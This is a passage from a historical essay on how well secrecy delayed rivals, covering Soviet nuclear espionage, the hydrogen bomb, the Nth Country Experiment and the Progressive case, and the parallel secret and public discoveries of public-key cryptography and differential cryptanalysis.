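The historian Michael Gordin thinks Groves's critics were closer to the truth, because a general outline of the American programme could save a rival a lot of time. A country starting from nothing had to choose among several expensive ways of making bomb material. The Smyth Report described the ones the Americans had used. It explained that they had settled on graphite and uranium as the easiest route to a chain reaction, and mentioned the carbon measurements that Szilard had fought to keep out of print.

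Secrecy limited the value of spying, because Kurchatov could show stolen papers to hardly anyone. But the Soviet government could give the published Smyth Report to every engineer it recruited. Gordin describes engineers and workers using it as a checklist of problems and an introduction to nuclear engineering. The spies supplied much finer detail, particularly about the design of the bomb, but the report may have helped more people.

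### Uranium, factories and people

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. It had barely looked for deposits on its own territory, and the United States was trying to buy up or seize supplies elsewhere. American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area of Germany that was about to become part of the Soviet zone, and Groves had ordered the bombing of a plant near Berlin that had produced uranium metal.

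The Americans missed some of the uranium in Germany. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there in May 1945 and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. Kurchatov thought this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If he was right, it saved about as much time on the reactor as Fuchs, by some estimates, saved on the bomb. The two savings are not directly comparable, because having a reactor a year early does not guarantee having a bomb a year early.

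Groves believed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Within a year Soviet prospectors had found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, which supplied most of the early project's uranium. The attempt to deny the Soviet Union uranium caused it serious trouble, but the policy relied on a mistaken belief about how rare uranium was.

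Mining took far more labour than physics. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, according to official Soviet figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, and more than 100,000 were mining or prospecting in the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 worked in construction, which left about 100,000 for the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. Prison camps supplied much of the manual labour. A stolen design could have saved work for only a small part of this workforce.

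The Soviet Union had great trouble producing bomb material. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the country had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production. In a reply to readers of his essay *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) notes that other spies supplied some information on producing bomb material, but the Soviet Union had to work out most of it itself. He considers this production the bulk of the work of making a nuclear weapon.

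Experienced people could supply some of what the documents lacked. Kurchatov's *Handwritten notes* (1946) of a January 1946 meeting record that Stalin told him to use Germany "to the utmost", including its people and factories. The Soviet Union took about 200 German specialists for the project. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, had made uranium metal for the German programme and became a key figure at a Soviet plant that produced it. After the 1949 test he became the only German to receive the title of Hero of Socialist Labour.

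The project could not have used this intelligence without Soviet physicists who understood it. Most of its leading scientists came from a group of Leningrad institutes that had studied nuclear physics since the early 1930s. In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, working under Kurchatov, discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Scientists who had made discoveries like this could recognize what was important in a foreign report and test whether it was right.

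This strong tradition has also encouraged some exaggeration. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, quote Petrzhak's opinion that Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942 if not for the war. That seems unlikely, because the Soviet Union still had no adequate source of uranium in 1945.

### Estimates of the time saved

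Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) took the remark from a magazine interview and reported no calculation behind it. Dean could not have seen Soviet records, and his estimate covered only Fuchs.

Holloway interviewed Khariton and other veterans and studied the pre-war research. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he concluded that without intelligence the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years after the actual test. This matches Khariton's estimate of the time the stolen plans saved, but Khariton was one of Holloway's sources, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their estimates independently.

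Gordin is more doubtful that espionage saved much time, because the Soviet scientists repeated so much of the work, but he thinks it may have greatly reduced their uncertainty. The project's leaders feared prison or worse if the first test failed, so they had good reason to value a design that was known to explode. Wellerstein also thinks the repetition makes the time saved hard to quantify.

These estimates are easier to reconcile by considering which part of the project finished last. A plutonium bomb needs both a working design and enough plutonium, so

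date of first test ≈ the later of (design ready, plutonium ready).

If the plutonium would have been ready in mid-1949 with or without the spies, the time saved by the stolen design depends on when Soviet physicists would have finished their own. If they would have finished by 1948, the stolen design saved them effort and worry but no time. If they would have needed until 1951, it saved two years. Kurchatov's original target was 1947, but records of delays at the plants suggest that plutonium was holding up the project by the end, and a finished design could not have supplied it.

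The time saved by the stolen plutonium design also has a rough upper limit. Holloway says that the Soviet Union would have made its first bomb from enriched uranium, using a simpler design, if the uranium had been ready. That route became available in 1951 at the earliest, so even a complete failure to design a plutonium bomb might have delayed the first test by only two or three years. This assumes that enrichment would have gone just as quickly without espionage or the Smyth Report, both of which helped with it. If enrichment would have been slower, the limit is higher.

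Two or three years seems a reasonable upper estimate of the time the spies saved the Soviet Union, and the true figure could be much smaller. It was a real gain by the standard well-informed officials applied to secrecy. Wellerstein explains that people like Groves wanted secrecy to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build, and did not suppose it could prevent one forever.

### What the records cannot settle

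The archives show that the Soviet bomb project was two years behind Kurchatov's first schedule. Many Americans mistakenly thought in 1949 that the Soviet Union had built its bomb astonishingly fast.

But archives cannot show how a Soviet project would have gone without spies. That depends on which mistakes the physicists would have made, how quickly they would have noticed them, and what Stalin would have done. Without foreign reports, he might not have set up Kurchatov's laboratory during the war. But the laboratory was so small in 1945 that starting it later might have delayed the bomb by less than the three years between Stalin's first order and the crash programme. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from early work on the hydrogen bomb, when one Soviet team saw stolen material and another did not.

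The documents also don't fully show what individuals thought. Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive power. Truman remembered Stalin replying that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Britain's foreign secretary, who was standing nearby, remembered Stalin only thanking Truman, and Stalin's interpreter remembered a silent nod. Since three witnesses disagreed about one short exchange, it is hard to be confident about what Stalin would have ordered if circumstances had been different.

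The benefit to the United States of a longer monopoly is just as uncertain. The country had only nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 56 in 1948, and Carnegie Quarterly reports that Stalin knew from Fuchs how few there were. This may have made him harder to intimidate, whether or not it sped up his own project. By 1953 the American stockpile had grown to about 1,000. Holloway recalls a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory which concluded that even this would not have been enough to win a war against the Soviet Union. The laboratory was not a neutral judge, but if it was right, a monopoly until 1952 would have given the United States more bargaining power without the means to win a war outright.

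## How quickly others rediscovered nuclear secrets

Espionage makes it hard to tell how long the secrets of the atomic bomb would have lasted without it. The hydrogen bomb provides somewhat clearer evidence, because the American design that Fuchs gave Moscow could not work. American physicists found the idea behind the successful two-stage bomb in early 1951, a year after Fuchs confessed, and four other countries later built bombs of the same type. The table shows how long each country took to get from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb test. The dates come from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), except the Soviet hydrogen bomb date, which is for the two-stage test of 1955.

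| Country | First atomic test | First two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Interval | Years after the American hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 years | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 years | 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 years | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 years | 15 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 years | 16 |

The United States hid the idea behind the hydrogen bomb from both France and China, which were working on it at much the same time. China built one within three years of its first atomic test and France took eight, so something other than American secrecy must explain most of the difference. France even took longer than the United States, which had to invent the bomb without knowing that one was possible.

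The intervals are a crude measure of how hard the idea was to find, because a country could start work on a hydrogen bomb before its first atomic test, as the Soviet Union did, or put it off. The Americans spent much of their interval on the unworkable design, then needed less than two years to test the right idea once they had it.

Some of these countries may also have had help. The Pentagon's 1970 task force cited the British hydrogen bomb as an example of rediscovery. But Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, said British scientists told him in 1960 that they got the idea by analysing radioactive debris that the United States had collected from the 1955 Soviet test and given to them. This is closer to reverse engineering than to independent discovery.

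### Did fallout give away the hydrogen bomb?

Hirsch and Mathews (1990) recount Bethe's story about the British in *The H-Bomb*. They suspected that the Soviet Union had learned the idea the same way, from the American test of November 1952. They relied on interviews with Bethe and on a secret history of the project that he wrote in 1952.

Bethe wrote in that history that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong", so Fuchs's information would have misled Soviet physicists. He also thought the Americans had reached the right design through a series of accidents, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Yet the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb only three years after the United States, about the time Bethe thought it would take to analyse the American fallout and build a bomb from what it revealed.

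Fallout could reveal a lot about a bomb. Vannevar Bush, who had wanted to postpone the 1952 test, testified that the Americans had learned from the debris of the first Soviet atomic bomb what type it was and how it was made. But Hirsch and Mathews had no evidence that Soviet scientists had learned the idea from the American debris, and neither did Bethe, who said he could not prove it.

Participants in the Soviet project replied in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) that they had found their own way to the bomb. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but later research has made their account more plausible. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) uses newly available Soviet sources to trace the bomb's development through the Sloika, or "layer cake", a different design that the Soviet Union had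 tested in August 1953. American experts had dismissed the Sloika as a dead end. Its designers planned much larger versions, but by mid-1954 they were finding these very difficult to build at a reasonable size and cost. They then came up with the two-stage idea, and an early drawing of the new bomb includes a Sloika as one of its parts.

The timing also counts against the fallout theory. Soviet scientists were still struggling to enlarge the Sloika in 1954, which would be odd if they had found the answer in debris from November 1952. They could have collected the debris and understood it only later, once they knew from their own work what to look for, but there is no good evidence for this either.

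Fuchs may have been more useful than Bethe thought. In May 1946 he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent at Los Alamos that contained one of the ideas behind the later hydrogen bomb. According to *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018), a former Soviet intelligence chief told a conference in 1996 that he had collected the documents from Fuchs in London in March 1948. If so, the Soviet Union took about six years to use the idea, compared with almost five for the United States, which had it from the start.

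A rival claim that a spy at Los Alamos passed on the finished idea has less support. According to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008), historians thought the case for it sketchy but worth investigating.

The likeliest account at present is that Soviet physicists put the idea together largely by themselves, with a stolen ingredient that neither side had at first known how to use. Their early work also allows a rough comparison, since a team that saw stolen material worked on a design like the one the Americans abandoned, while a team that did not see it came up with the Sloika. The stolen plans clearly did not speed up the first team's work, but the teams differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the plans held anyone back.

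The three-year American lead in testing a two-stage hydrogen bomb seems to have come mostly from having the idea first. The United States had it in early 1951 and tested it some 20 months later. The Soviet Union had it about three years after the Americans and took about as long to test it. A shortage of plutonium had held up the first Soviet atomic bomb in its final stage, but the main obstacle to the hydrogen bomb was the missing idea. If the United States had published the idea in 1951, and a lack of materials had not held the Soviet Union back, the two countries might have tested at about the same time. Secrecy could therefore have delayed the Soviet test by up to three years. That is a long time to gain by keeping a scientific principle secret, but this one was unusually hard to think of.

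### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how well secrecy protected the atomic bomb by asking two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one from public information. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected most of what is known about it.

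The physicists had recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work. They could use published literature, unclassified technical help and the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate in writing with the committee overseeing them, because an expert's reaction might have told them they were on the right track. They had security clearances only because anything they designed would be "born secret".

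The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime bomb types, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two laboratory reviewers remarked that a real country's government might have cared more about quick results.

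The experiment's supervisor, James Frank, told the pair that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department announcement called the design workable. But Wellerstein (2012) points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the government has censored nearly all the technical evaluation. In the uncensored fragments, the reviewers wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the designers' figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch is that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most.

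A more recently declassified report supports the official view a little. When Frank introduced the physicists' briefings to other agencies, he described the experiment as a success, but he had supervised it, so his verdict was hardly independent. The design might well have produced a nuclear explosion, but nobody outside the government can say how large it would have been.

The participants were not typical either. Frank said they were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Unlike the scientists at wartime Los Alamos, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of later publications on related subjects. They did not think the same approach would work for a hydrogen bomb, and wrote that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing."

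A paper design also leaves out most of the work. The experiment's report estimated that a country would need about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants to make its plutonium, and about $10 million a year to run them with a staff of several hundred. The country would then have to make the bomb's parts and assemble them safely. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The Livermore result suggests he was nearly right about the theory, at least for people who came later. But his laboratory eventually had a technical staff of about 3,000.

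### The Progressive case

Howard Morland had much less training than the Livermore physicists when he set out to explain the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*. He had taken a few undergraduate science courses and worked as a pilot and carpenter. For six months he read, visited weapons plants and museums, and questioned officials and scientists. The editors sent a draft to several reviewers, including four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who later described the affair in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981).

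The four had never worked on hydrogen bombs. They found serious errors in the draft. Some of its ideas were new to them, but they thought any well-qualified research group would come up with these if it tried. The article gave none of the quantities needed to make a bomb work, and they judged that a country starting from it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. They could not tell how closely Morland's diagrams resembled a real weapon.

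Another reviewer passed the draft to a political scientist, who sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors then submitted the final version themselves and asked officials to check its accuracy. The government sued in March 1979, and a court blocked publication for about half a year. MacKenzie says that by trying to stop the article, the government in effect officially confirmed some of Morland's inferences. A foreign scientist who would otherwise have had to treat the article as an amateur's guess now knew that the American government thought at least part of it worth suppressing.

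The physicist Jeremy Bernstein recalls in *Inference* (2021) that in 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had several thousand copies of *Scientific American* destroyed because of an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe had been careful to leave out secrets, but the commission thought readers would learn something merely from seeing a person of his standing write about the subject.

The lawsuit also encouraged other people to look for hydrogen bomb secrets. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. It was there because someone had declassified it by mistake.

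The case is good evidence that a determined outsider could piece together the general idea of a secret that thousands of people had worked with for 27 years. It is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because some of Morland's sources were insiders, including Teller, one of the bomb's inventors, who had written one of the encyclopedia articles. Research on controlling fusion to generate power is a better example of independent discovery. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all kept their research secret, and it turned out to be similar when they presented it at a conference in Geneva in 1958. Bernstein thought the Russians had more to teach the Americans than the other way round.

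### How much the documents were worth

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that building nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that each new country has to recreate much of it, even with complete plans. If written instructions were enough, a country with the plans and the materials should have been able to copy a bomb easily.

Britain was a good test because it had both written information and experienced people. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some helped write a manual from memory after the United States cut Britain off. They still did not know how to do many practical jobs, such as making crucibles that molten plutonium would not damage. In 1944 British officials had planned a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 it had over 5,000, including more than 1,000 on weapons. The British took five years to build a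 bomb and had to change the design they had meant to copy. The Soviet Union took four years after receiving Fuchs's description, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken.

These times depended on more than tacit knowledge. Both countries had to build the industry that made the bomb material, and Britain's project struggled to get skilled staff from other parts of government. Pakistan is a more direct test, if press reports are right that China gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis judges that the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to make one.

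MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that computer programs could not replace experience and that a prediction within 25 percent of a bomb's actual yield was "pretty good". But as MacKenzie acknowledges, these designers mostly worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and some of the testimony came from people campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests.

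The record of first tests is harder to reconcile with the argument that the missing skills were hard to recreate. According to MacKenzie, every country that had followed the United States in testing a bomb by the mid-1990s seems to have succeeded the first time. North Korea was a later exception, with a first test in 2006 that yielded less than a kiloton. In their newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their evidence fits a delay of some years better than a lasting barrier.

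The delay has probably shrunk as well. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that even developing countries may now be technically able to enrich uranium with basic centrifuges. Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In his view, access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because the machines stayed much the same while countries' abilities improved. Equipment that anyone can buy can also replace skill. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands" and now needs a standard machine.

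Rivals need time to acquire tacit knowledge whether or not anyone classifies it. If the United States had published its bomb designs in 1945, other countries would still have had to learn how to cast, machine and assemble the parts. The more of the delay MacKenzie and Spinardi can attribute to tacit knowledge, the less of it was due to keeping documents secret. Secrecy did more to protect skills when it kept people apart. The 1946 law, for example, stopped British scientists from going back to Los Alamos to ask how the Americans had done things nobody had written down.

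## Cryptography developed in secret and in the open

The effect of secrecy is easier to see in cryptography than in nuclear weapons, because encryption is mostly mathematics. Building a nuclear weapon took uranium, factories and skilled workers as well as ideas, so it is hard to say how much delay came from secrecy alone. In the 1970s, British government cryptographers working in secret and American academics working in public found the same new way to encrypt messages, so the two approaches can be compared.

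### One discovery, made twice

Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand, and an army had to deliver keys to all its units. James Ellis, who worked at the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that this was difficult for the armed forces in the 1960s. Like everyone else, he assumed that it was unavoidable, because if the recipient knew nothing that an eavesdropper did not, the eavesdropper could read any message the recipient could.

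Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. The report, whose author is unknown, proposed that the person listening to a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear a jumble, but the listener knew what noise he had added and could subtract it. The caller and listener needed no shared secret, because the listener had taken part in disguising the message. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way. In bed one night, he proved in a few minutes that it was possible in principle, and he circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970.

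Ellis's proof used three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper could also have. The recipient picks a secret random number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*, in the open. The sender looks up *x* and the message together in the second table and sends back the result. The recipient then uses the third table to turn that reply and *k* into the original message. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't recover the message without *k*. Such tables would be far too large to build, and Ellis, who was weak in number theory, left it to others to find a formula that did the same job.

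Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined from Cambridge, found one in 1973. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard when they are large. His method works like this with tiny numbers:

1. The recipient picks two primes, *P* = 3 and *Q* = 5, and keeps them secret. She announces only their product, *N* = 15.
2. The sender wants to send the message 2. He raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and keeps the remainder. Since 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which leaves 8 when divided by 15, he sends 8.
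3. The recipient looks for a number *P′* such that *P* × *P′* leaves 1 when divided by *Q* − 1. Here 3 × 3 = 9, which leaves 1 when divided by 4, so *P′* = 3. In the same way, 5 × 1 leaves 1 when divided by *P* − 1 = 2, so *Q′* = 1.
4. She computes 8³ = 512, which leaves 2 when divided by 5, and 8¹ = 8, which leaves 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, which is the message.

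An eavesdropper sees 15 and 8 and may know the whole method, but needs 3 and 5, the factors of 15, to reverse it. Anyone can factor 15, but no published method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen product hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time.

Their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 3 and 7. One person secretly picks 2 and sends the remainder of 3² divided by 7, which is 2. The other secretly picks 5 and sends the remainder of 3⁵ divided by 7, which is 5. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number. The first gets 5² = 25 and the second gets 2⁵ = 32. Both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, so they now share the key 4, which neither of them sent.

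At Stanford University, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the general idea in June 1976. In November they published the same method of agreeing on a key that Williamson had found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then found the method now called RSA, after their initials. Cocks's scheme is a special case of RSA that always raises the message to the power *N*. RSA lets the recipient choose a smaller power, which makes encryption quicker.

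| Step | In secret | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that it is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A scheme that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, written up in August 1976 but found earlier | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months on paper |

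The academics started later than GCHQ but took only ten months to get from the general idea to a scheme based on factoring, while GCHQ took almost four years. Cocks later recalled that he needed only about half an hour once a colleague had described the problem to him. Much of GCHQ's time was therefore spent waiting for the right person to hear about the problem, which is less of an obstacle when an idea is published in a journal.

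These dates depend on papers that GCHQ released in 1997. In *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999), the historian Judith Field complains that the agency put only electronic versions online and would not supply the originals, so nobody could rule out alterations. But an internal National Security Agency (NSA) memo from October 1976 credits the idea behind the Stanford method to a Top Secret paper that Williamson wrote in 1974. Bomgardner describes the memo in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's own history centre. The memo is good evidence for at least Williamson's part of the story, because it long predates any public claim by GCHQ.

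### Why the secret discovery had so little effect

GCHQ is not known to have put its discovery to any important use before the academics published theirs. Secrecy was probably part of the reason. In one of his papers Williamson admitted, "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption." He had no proof that the method was secure and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell points out that an academic could have asked the best mathematicians in the world.

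The academics had no proof that their work was secure either, but they could invite people to attack it. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA and offered readers $100 for decrypting a message, which meant factoring a 129-digit number. Nobody managed it until 1994. Years of failed public attacks gave users some confidence in RSA, though not proof. Williamson could not get the same kind of confidence from a few cleared colleagues.

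Secrecy may also have kept the discovery from people in government who needed it. One of the top American designers of systems for verifying arms control treaties told Campbell that he first learned of digital signatures, which use public-key methods to prove who sent a message, from *Scientific American*, and started work at once. By 1986, American monitoring equipment around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan used RSA. Still, a security clearance might not have helped him. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British never thought of digital signatures.

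Schneier thinks the British missed the importance of their discovery because they worked for the military. Soldiers belong to a hierarchy that can hand out keys, and unlike businesses and private individuals, they seldom need to communicate securely with strangers. This may be a little unfair to Ellis, who started from the armed forces' trouble with keys. But the first American military device to use public-key methods, a secure telephone called the STU-III, did not arrive until the 1980s. The NSA had known about the idea since 1976 at the latest and could read all the public research, so secrecy cannot account for most of that delay.

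Demand for encryption outside governments also developed slowly. Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that "there was no demand" even after good systems became available. Ordinary people began using public-key methods in large numbers only when they started shopping on the web in the mid-1990s, almost 20 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper.

If GCHQ had published Cocks's scheme in 1973, academics would have had it about three years earlier, but most of the public would probably have started using it at about the same time, because uptake was slowed more by the lack of a market than by secrecy. Secrecy better explains why Britain gained so little from being first, since the patents, the companies and the reputation went to Americans.

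GCHQ also kept its role secret long after the method was public. Diffie heard rumours and in 1982 persuaded Ellis to meet him in a pub in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based. Ellis denied being a cryptographer. Diffie then suddenly asked how he had come to invent the method. According to Bomgardner, Ellis replied, "that is what you did." The British public did not learn of GCHQ's role until 1997.

### An attack that stayed secret for 16 years

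Differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, stayed secret much longer, and its secrecy was more valuable. The story begins with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s and the American government adopted for civilian use in 1977. DES repeatedly mixes a message with a secret key and passes it through small substitution tables. IBM and the NSA refused to explain how they had chosen the tables, and some academics suspected a hidden weakness.

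The tables were in fact unusually strong. In 1990 Adi Shamir and Eli Biham, another Israeli cryptographer, published an attack that uses pairs of messages. The mixing step adds the key to the message bit by bit, without carrying. If ⊕ stands for this kind of addition, two messages *a* and *b* that meet the same key *k* give

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

When two messages are mixed with the same key, the key cancels out of the difference between them. An attacker who chooses both messages therefore knows the difference after mixing, but not either result. In a poorly designed cipher, the tables turn certain differences into certain others much more often than chance would. The attacker can follow these patterns through the cipher and work out which keys fit the output.

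DES resisted this attack surprisingly well. The best version that Biham and Shamir found needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept quiet, because explaining the design would have revealed a powerful attack on many other ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

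IBM and the NSA knew about the attack at least 16 years before academics published it, compared with a lead of three to six years for the main steps in public-key encryption. Meanwhile, other designers produced ciphers that were vulnerable to it, such as FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT published in 1987 and Biham and Shamir broke. Nobody has revealed whether the NSA used the attack on foreign governments' ciphers, so the length of their lead is much better documented than its value.

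The secret may have lasted partly because so few people outside governments studied cryptography. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted only a few dozen researchers in the field, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Researchers worked publicly on ciphers like DES for many more years before anyone published the attack.

The NSA's treatment of the DES key was less helpful to users. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, declassified records show that the agency wanted to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made a search through all of them 256 times easier. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim that the NSA weakened DES "totally false". The shorter key gave an advantage to anyone who could afford a powerful enough computer, and such computers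 became cheaper. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

### Why codebreakers need secrecy more than codemakers do

Ellis wrote that cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it. This is much truer of breaking codes than of making them. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have tried to design ciphers that remain secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. The owner of such a cipher can publish it, let strangers look for mistakes, and replace the key if it is stolen. A codebreaker cannot publish a method for criticism without warning the target.

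Venona, the American effort to read Soviet cables, depended on a mistake of this kind. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers and disguised them by adding random digits from a pad, without carrying. If nobody uses the same page twice, this cipher is unbreakable. But early in the war the Soviet Union printed thousands of duplicate pages. When two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ used the same random digits *k*, the codebreakers could subtract one intercepted text from the other:

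(*m*₁ + *k*) − (*m*₂ + *k*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂.

The random digits cancel out, leaving the difference between two meaningful messages, which a patient codebreaker can sometimes untangle. The Americans began this work in 1943 and eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked among the American codebreakers, told Moscow about their work. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed many of its ciphers, probably because of him, and the Americans could no longer read much of its current traffic. But they already had copies of the old cables and went on decrypting them until 1980.

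The government kept Venona secret until 1995. Prosecutors could not use the decrypted cables in court without revealing them, which is another reason Ted Hall, the spy at Los Alamos, escaped prosecution. Soviet officials knew the main facts by the end of the 1940s, so for most of those years the government was mainly keeping Venona secret from the American public and courts. It still had some reason to do so, because Soviet officials did not know exactly which cables the Americans had read.

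Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, shows how valuable a well-kept secret of this kind can be. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company. They had it sell machines that the NSA and its German counterpart could break, and more than 100 countries bought them. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018, and journalists revealed the full story only in 2020. The operation depended on secrecy because the customers would have stopped using the machines if they had known about it.

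The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so the operation gave the United States much more information about other countries than about its main rivals. Secrecy in code-making also hurt the company's customers, who did not know who really owned it and had bought designs that outside experts could not freely inspect.

### The NSA and the universities, 1977–1981

The NSA both made and broke codes, and codemakers and codebreakers often want opposite things from the same research. Wallerstein reports that the agency worried that foreign governments might learn to make ciphers it could not break, or notice that their existing ones were weak. It also worried that public research might shorten the working life of American equipment, some of which had been in use since shortly after the Second World War.

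In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He warned that publishing and presenting cryptography research might break arms export law. Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present such work at an institute conference that October. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought they could legally go ahead. Hellman remembered him adding that Stanford would defend them but could not go to jail for them.

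Hellman presented the students' papers because the university could more easily defend a professor, and the students stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action. Inman denied that the agency was behind the letter, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

The government had clearer powers over patents. In 1978 it used the 1951 invention secrecy law to order George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone outside the government how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the other in October.

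The NSA also tried to influence which research received money. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic science, agreed to let the agency comment on proposals. The NSA had already approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to an internal history, his proposal was so vague that "the Agency did not spot the threat." In 1980 the NSA warned that publishing the results of new projects by Rivest and Adleman could seriously harm national security, and suggested they contact it about funding. Adleman feared his work would become secret. He eventually got his grant from the foundation, on condition that he report anything that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a review.

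Inman wanted a cryptography law similar to the Atomic Energy Act, but according to the NSA's history it was "dead on arrival" in Congress. He then turned to a group of academics and an NSA lawyer, which in 1981 proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency when submitting them to journals. Neither authors nor journals would have to obey the agency's requests. Davida, the only member to vote against the plan, thought it might lead to compulsory censorship.

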